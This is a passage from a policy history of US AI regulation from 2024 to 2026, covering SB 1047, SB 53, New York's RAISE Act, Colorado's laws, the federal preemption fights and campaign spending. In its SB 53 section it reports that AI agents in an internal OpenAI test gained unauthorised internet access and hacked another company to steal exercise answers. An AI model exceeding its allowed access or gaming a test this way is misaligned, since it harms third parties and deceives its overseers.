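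The opponents' argument about the burden on developers was stronger than their argument that the risks were speculative. If the risks never appeared, companies would have spent money on audits and legal advice for nothing, though the amount would have been small compared with a training cost of $100 million. The fine-tuning rule could have harmed them more, by discouraging some developers from releasing open models at all.

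### Newsom's present-use argument

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. But in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he disagreed that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only large models. Smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, he said, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills he had signed that month on "specific, known risks".

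IBM had made this argument for use-based rules to the US Senate in 2023, and many civil-society groups also made it. Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, and Biden's officials had set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data for the same reason. But that supports adding a rule for small models, not dropping the one for large models. Use-based rules are also poorly suited to the harms in the bill. A list of high-risk uses works for banks and employers, who use AI openly for a known purpose, but someone who wants help making a virus will not disclose that purpose.

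California's legislature also did not send Newsom the sort of rule his argument implied. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's second attempt in two years to regulate automated decision-making failed at the last moment because the bill never came up for a vote, Pluribus News reported. Legislators did pass narrower bills on subjects such as digital replicas of actors and AI-generated images of child abuse.

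In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible development worldwide. Mowshowitz replied to Newsom line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and argued that the bill had mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. A year later, Newsom signed a law that came close to that description.

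### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts for a report, in which they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, to match their recommendations, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state law on catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

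New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the final text on 27 March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
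| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The New York statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user, so companies must plan for and report loss of control.

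SB 53 largely lets a company decide what its plan contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A weak plan can therefore satisfy the law, though customers, journalists and employees can see its weaknesses.

SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions in its last weeks as a bill. San Francisco Public Press found that amendments removed outside audits, one of the expert report's main recommendations. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which works out to $20,000 per death if a disaster killed 50 people. Companies may redact trade secrets from their published plans, and the state has no power to see the redacted text, as it would have had under SB 1047.

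Whistleblower protections also shrank. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, while SB 53 covers only employees with critical safety roles. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the change to late amendments. Wiener's office said it could not explain who had asked for individual edits.

New York's legislators first passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It had fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and gave officials access to most redacted material. It also required reports of events that had only increased the risk of serious harm, such as the theft of a model. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes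 the changes to industry pressure.

Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and a new office in the state's financial regulator. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists disclosures about who owns a developer. But theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, now counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute had criticised the same condition in California's law, SB 53, arguing that the theft makes the whole model insecure and leads to the injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, explained that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

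The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have been able to register since 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public will not see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Governor Hochul said in September that the state could also require an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it and the other two frontier laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

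### Why disclosure passed where liability had failed

Disclosure cost the companies little, since many of them already did much of what the law requires. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* notes that many of the duties were already standard practice at large AI companies, and sixteen developers had promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A law that requires disclosure from every company may even help a careful one, because its rivals can no longer save money by not disclosing.

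People can also support disclosure without agreeing about the danger. To hold a developer liable under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide how much risk of catastrophe is unreasonable, which scientists cannot agree on. A sceptic who expects few incidents can still accept a duty to report them. Woodside called disclosure "evidence-generating policy", meaning that legislators could use the reports to see where stricter rules were needed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also describes transparency as a source of information for later policy, chosen instead of limits on what models can do.

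SB 53's revenue threshold exempted most companies that might have opposed the bill. San Francisco Public Press listed only five covered companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic publicly supported the bill, Google took no public position, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as compliant with the state's rules. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Although SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, more senators voted against it than had voted against SB 1047 in May 2024. Lobbying of the governor and committee members probably mattered more than opinion in the chamber.

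MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, predicted that Newsom's signature would give Hochul political cover to sign the RAISE Act. It also thought similar laws in the two states would help answer the complaint that state rules formed a "patchwork", which was becoming the main argument for federal preemption of state laws.

The first serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exercise. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

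Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and it probably would have had a better chance of doing so. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and it did not require an injury. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing test answers did not increase the risk of mass casualties. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still thought federal rules were the better answer.

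### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While legislators were revising SB 53 in August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025). Encode, which had three full-time employees, had worked on the bill. On 10 October, after Newsom had signed it, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 (Goldman, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 2025).

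Calvin was one of several targets. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said the company had demanded all its communications with journalists, legislators, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Elon Musk funded him.

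Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a routine part of Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure, and were meant to find out whether competitors were backing OpenAI's critics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver them was standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

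The explanation is reasonable for questions about money, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and a party to a lawsuit may want to know whether its opponent paid for such help. The Decoder also reported a demand for private communications about the legislation. The explanation is much less convincing there, because a state bill on safety plans had no obvious connection with the dispute over OpenAI's structure. The timing does not prove a motive, since the lawsuit had its own schedule, and there is no sign that the subpoenas changed the text of SB 53. But whatever OpenAI intended, a group with three employees has to use scarce time and money to answer such a demand, and others may hesitate to criticise the company.

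### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's legislators focused on harms that AI had already caused. Their 2024 law, SB 24-205, applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical care, an education or another necessity. It had no compute threshold, so even a simple tenant-screening program could be high-risk.

The law divided responsibility between developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it to make decisions about people. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unintended unequal effects. If a company sold hiring software to a hospital, the company had to document the software's purpose and known risks. The hospital had to have a risk-management programme and assess the software's impact every year. It also had to tell applicants about the software, explain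 any rejection and offer an appeal.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He objected that the law covered discriminatory results regardless of intent and worried about the burden on start-ups. Businesses made similar complaints about cost and scope. Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session, but later that year legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

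Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Musk's company xAI challenged it as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026 (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also promised not to enforce the law while legislators replaced it (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May, Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own high-risk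 rules as signs of the same concern.

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It removes several of the earlier act's requirements, including the duty of care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still disclose their use of such tools and keep records. They must also explain adverse decisions and provide human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

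An explanation and a human reviewer help the hospital applicant with her own case, but discrimination usually shows only when somebody compares many cases. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. So the hospital may never find out that its software rejects women more often than men. Ordinary discrimination law still forbids that, but the applicant would have to discover the pattern herself.

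Even the narrower law has met objections. Weiser's department published draft rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules went beyond the statute and that the state had not estimated their cost. He asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind it later. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

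### Which kind of rule met less resistance

Colorado's governor signed the first version of the state's law, SB 24-205, but legislators later repealed it, while California's catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. This comparison makes catastrophic-risk regulation look more successful than it was, because SB 53 was a disclosure law and SB 24-205 was not. SB 24-205 was closer to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, since both required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm. After the veto and the repeal, each state easily passed a law based mainly on disclosure. Companies most resisted a duty that could make them answerable for results, whether the victims were rejected tenants or the casualties of a future cyberattack.

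The number of regulated companies mattered too, as it did in the EU. Five developers had to comply with SB 53, while Colorado's law covered employers, landlords, banks, hospitals and schools, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. Legislators hear from such businesses in every district. California's 2024 session supports this explanation, because the legislature passed SB 1047 but not Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions.

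A focus on present harm did not stop California from passing a law on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. The law dealt with children rather than discrimination, and it covered a few chatbot companies rather than every employer. California has since also adopted rules on automated decisions, but through regulations under its privacy law. These regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law, though Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside their scope.

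## The dispute over federal override of state AI laws

As states passed AI laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block their enforcement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law. Congress normally preempts state laws by replacing them with a national rule, but this bill did not include one.

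Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the proposal. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its clauses deal with spending or revenue. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) explained. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his 5 June text applied to $500 million in new grants, so states would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws.

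### The patchwork and the race with China

The moratorium's supporters included Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) reported that they wanted to prevent an unworkable patchwork of state rules. Google and OpenAI also favoured leaving AI regulation to Congress instead of the states, according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

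A chatbot company sells much the same product in every state, so in practice it may have to meet the strictest version of each rule. The legal bills are also harder for a start-up to bear than for Google. By Reason's count, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force by July 2025 and almost 1,000 more were pending. But many of these laws dealt with separate subjects, and a company can obey both one state's law on deepfakes and another's on hiring. The patchwork argument supports a single national standard much better than it supports ten years with no standard.

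President Trump later added the argument that it was too risky to let states clutter the rules for an industry that was racing China and driving the economy, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that would slow the training of frontier models, but no state had such a rule in force in mid-2025. A law that makes landlords explain why their software rejected a tenant costs landlords money, but it probably does not help a Chinese laboratory build a better model.

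### Who opposed the moratorium, and why

The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Their reasons varied.

Child safety was the most popular reason for opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, welcomed the moratorium's defeat as a way to protect children from "completely unregulated AI". Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee thought the original text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Her state, home of the country-music industry, had also passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate artists without their permission.

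Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, made a consumer protection argument against the moratorium. "States can fight robocalls, deepfakes and provide safe autonomous vehicle laws," she said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to suspending laws their own states valued, or worried about the broadband grants.

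Catastrophic risk was a less prominent reason for opposing the moratorium. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 while Scott Wiener was working on SB 53 in California, so the moratorium would have stopped the first state laws on frontier models before they took effect. The industry was not united on the moratorium, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the New York Times that month that ten years was far too long when AI was advancing so quickly.

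Blackburn at first agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Critics replied that this would still leave consumers exposed while Congress had no broad AI law of its own, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

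The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal and blamed "outside interests" for its failure. Once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail. The vote shows that the moratorium had lost its defenders on the Senate floor, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

### Two action plans

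Trump's officials returned to the subject within weeks, in an AI Action Plan published on 23 July. The plan promised faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider each state's AI rules before distributing AI funding. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. In Public Citizen's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, J.B. Branch described the funding clause more harshly, writing that states were "held hostage" and had to stop protecting residents or lose money. That was a prediction about how officials would use the clause, since the plan did not define a prudent law.

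More than 90 organisations, including labour unions, environmental-justice groups and consumer nonprofits, had published a rival People's AI Action Plan the day before. They called Trump's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped organise the plan, predicted that whenever the groups asked "What about our jobs, our air, water, our children?", officials would respond by asking about China. She wanted to preserve "baseline protections for the public".

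Kak listed only harms that were present or that people could already see coming. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, gave a longer list in his response to the White House. It included untruthful output, energy use, discrimination and concentrated wealth, and ended with "catastrophic risks". A consumer group could oppose Trump's plan on almost every ground in the debate without ranking them.

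### Preemption by executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass, but opponents in both parties kept it out. Public Citizen's advocate told a House committee on 10 December that the moratorium, the defence bill proposal and a leaked draft executive order were one strategy (Branch, 2025, *From Principles to Policy*). He said its backers wanted federal law to be a "ceiling for accountability" rather than a floor for protection.

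Branch was persuasive about the sequence but less so about the money behind it. He counted $764.5 million in political spending by large technology and electronics companies in 2024 and 2025, and attributed the strategy to the industry. By his own figures, 46% of that came from Elon Musk, who had many reasons besides state AI laws for wanting Trump elected. He also cited a poll in which 97% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and security, but this does not show whether they wanted them from Washington or from their states.

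Trump signed the order the next day. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found objectionable. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some broadband money. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children.

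Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He was right about the basic rule. A federal statute can override a state law, and so can a regulation if Congress has given an agency that power, but a president's instruction to his own staff cannot. The order could, however, threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of grants.

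The threat did not work very well. Six months later, state legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, and ABC News found no sign that the White House had withheld any money. The Justice Department did join xAI's suit against Colorado, but the state changed its law before a court ruled.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Trump's order had asked the commission to explain when a state law forces companies to change truthful AI output and so to deceive consumers. On this theory, a developer that adjusts a model to avoid unequal results for different groups makes it less accurate. Colorado was by then an odd target because legislators had already repealed the law, as *Trump administration targets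 state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted. EPIC told the commission that it had no power to preempt state law.

The department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This support is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about laws that protect consumers and children. In September a federal judge refused to block the ban, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

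### The framework of March 2026 and what followed

Only Congress could settle the matter, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent it a legislative framework. Trump's advisers asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws that conflicted with it, and for protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. This was an improvement on the moratorium because it at least proposed that Congress write some rules. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

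Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, former heads of the Federal Communications Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust division, criticised the framework on different grounds in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They complained that much of the public debate had been about "doomsday scenarios", when the more immediate risk was that a handful of executives made the important decisions about AI. They argued that the framework listed AI's effects but ignored the concentrated power that caused them. They wanted an expert federal agency, which Altman and Gary Marcus had also asked senators for in 2023.

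In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect state rules on children or on companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

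If Congress set a five-day deadline for reporting serious incidents as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour rule, but California's 15-day rule would be overridden. A state law with a shorter deadline that applied to fewer companies would be harder to classify, and a judge would probably have to decide whether it was more protective overall. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals, so the state laws remained in force.

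### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some of the groups that opposed preemption had meanwhile tried to write down what they supported. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, brought them together for several drafting meetings, the last in New Orleans in January 2026. It published the result on 4 March, as Hardin (2026) announced in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

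The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. Individual signatories include Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio and Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death. Meredith Whittaker also signed, despite her distrust of existential-risk advocates, as did Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line of it.

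The signatories agreed on 33 short principles. On future harms, they want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled and the public strongly supports it. They would also forbid systems that can copy themselves or resist being shut down, and require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. On present harms, they want companies to:

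- stop exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots
- test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking
- label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work
- let people correct or delete their personal data, including in training sets
- accept legal liability for defects and inadequate safety controls

One principle covers both kinds of harm by calling for criminal penalties against executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm.

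This is much closer to what Timnit Gebru and her colleagues wanted in 2023 than the pause letter was. The signatories put responsibility on companies and mention monopolies, data rights and deception. But they never mention discrimination, and neither does the pause letter. No principle deals specifically with policing, data centres or the workers who label training data.

Leaving out discrimination was probably necessary to get both Bannon and the teachers' union to agree. The omission of data centres is more surprising, because they later became unpopular with voters across the political spectrum.

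Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said the organisers deliberately excluded industry leaders such as Altman and Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. AI Now, DAIR and EPIC are also missing from the list of organisations, though the list does not show whether anybody invited them. Without them, the coalition is politically broad but has few of the groups that know most about biased systems.

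The institute's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse it of "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The charge fits the ban on superintelligence, which would certainly slow some companies down, but not the principles on children, labels or liability, which do not depend on predictions of doom.

A better criticism is that many of the principles are too vague to disagree with. Everyone can support "genuine value creation", but a legislator could not turn it into a clause. The Project Liberty Institute made a similar point in its endorsement, writing that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they could become policy.

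The Future of Life Institute supported the text with a survey of 1,004 likely voters, *New Poll* (2026), which asked them to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Of the respondents, 73% wanted protection for children from manipulative AI, and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. These figures suggest that the principle on the most speculative harm was almost as popular as the one on the most familiar harm. But an advocacy group wrote the statements, and few people would choose one that opposed protecting children from manipulation.

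### Campaign money and the midterms

The institute also spent $8 million on advertisements in five states with Senate elections in 2026. Other groups gave their money to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the main spenders by their beliefs about AI.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
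|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
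| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All ten of the candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future, which wanted lighter rules, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. But by 6 November, super PACs on its side had spent $27.9 million on candidates, less than the $44.4 million spent by those that wanted stronger safeguards, according to Gage. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

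The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran in it. The industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

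After the primaries, both networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

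Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races undecided. The law firm calls AI a newly prominent issue and lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but not extinction, among the concerns raised by candidates of both parties.

It is less clear how many votes AI changed. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* for the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Both could be true, because a Democrat who disliked data centres would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway. The local measures are the clearest evidence because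 they didn't ask voters to choose between parties. Voters went against data centres in 40 out of 41 of them.

The results are poor evidence that campaign money works for either side. Gage warns that most of the ten defeated targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and that the Republicans Public First backed did badly too. The industry's losses may still matter in Congress if members now fear its money less. Hashim expected a frontier bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass in early 2027, though he acknowledged that Trump would have to sign it.

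### Shared beliefs or a shared opponent

Opponents of federal override share some beliefs. They think AI companies should be liable in court for the harm they cause, that promises are a poor substitute for law, and that developers should test products before selling them. A teachers' union and a group that fears AI could cause human extinction can both sincerely hold these views, and both signed a declaration that contains them.

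In Gage's account, the safety faction thinks advanced AI itself could be catastrophic, while left-wing populists think the problem is who controls it. These beliefs lead to different policies and different views of Anthropic. Someone who mainly fears the technology has reason to prefer that a careful company control it rather than a careless one, and so to welcome Anthropic's support, while someone who mainly fears corporate power has reason to see Anthropic as part of the problem. The American Federation of Teachers is in an awkward position because it signed the declaration with existential-risk advocates and also backs Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

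The alliance therefore seems to rest mainly on a shared opponent, though its members agree enough on liability and testing to produce a joint text. It has also had more success blocking measures than passing them. Its members defeated the moratorium and kept preemption out of the defence bill, which required only that they vote the same way. Writing a federal law requires choosing priorities, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the pressure to choose to divide even the winning party.

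The moratorium's breadth helped its opponents, because it threatened laws that each of them cared about. A narrower override would not threaten all of those laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, would have limited what states can demand of frontier developers but left alone state laws on children, consumers and hiring. Existential-risk advocates would have lost the most from it, and most of their allies would have had little at stake.

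## The warnings of 2026 and the White House accord

In April 2026, while Congress argued about state laws, Anthropic announced a new AI model, Mythos, that changed how the Trump administration saw the technology's dangers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the model's cybersecurity abilities as unprecedented. He writes that officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Their statements and actions both changed after Mythos.

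On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The Biden order he had revoked the year before required developers to report their test results but did not give officials early access to the models, so the new order went further in that respect.

Administration officials could support the new order without accepting an argument about extinction. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state or a criminal. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already listed cybersecurity in 2025 among the "demonstrable risks" that government testers should study, and Mythos gave officials an example of that risk.

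### Approval without published rules

The reviews soon affected OpenAI, which had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

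The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made government approval the normal practice for frontier models. It doubts that OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, because the company had seen the administration use export controls against Anthropic, a step the think tank calls unprecedented. This inference about OpenAI's motives is plausible. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023 but told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By July 2026, OpenAI was waiting for something close to a licence, although Congress had never created a licensing system.

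On 4 August the leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for the reviews. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public would not learn which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were. Smaller laboratories were unhappy. The same day, five Democratic senators complained to the administration about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). One of the five, Adam Schiff of California, later wrote a bill on the subject.

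A much broader group took up the complaint on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Alliance for Secure AI, as well as two free-market groups, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which had praised J.D. Vance's Paris speech against over-regulation.

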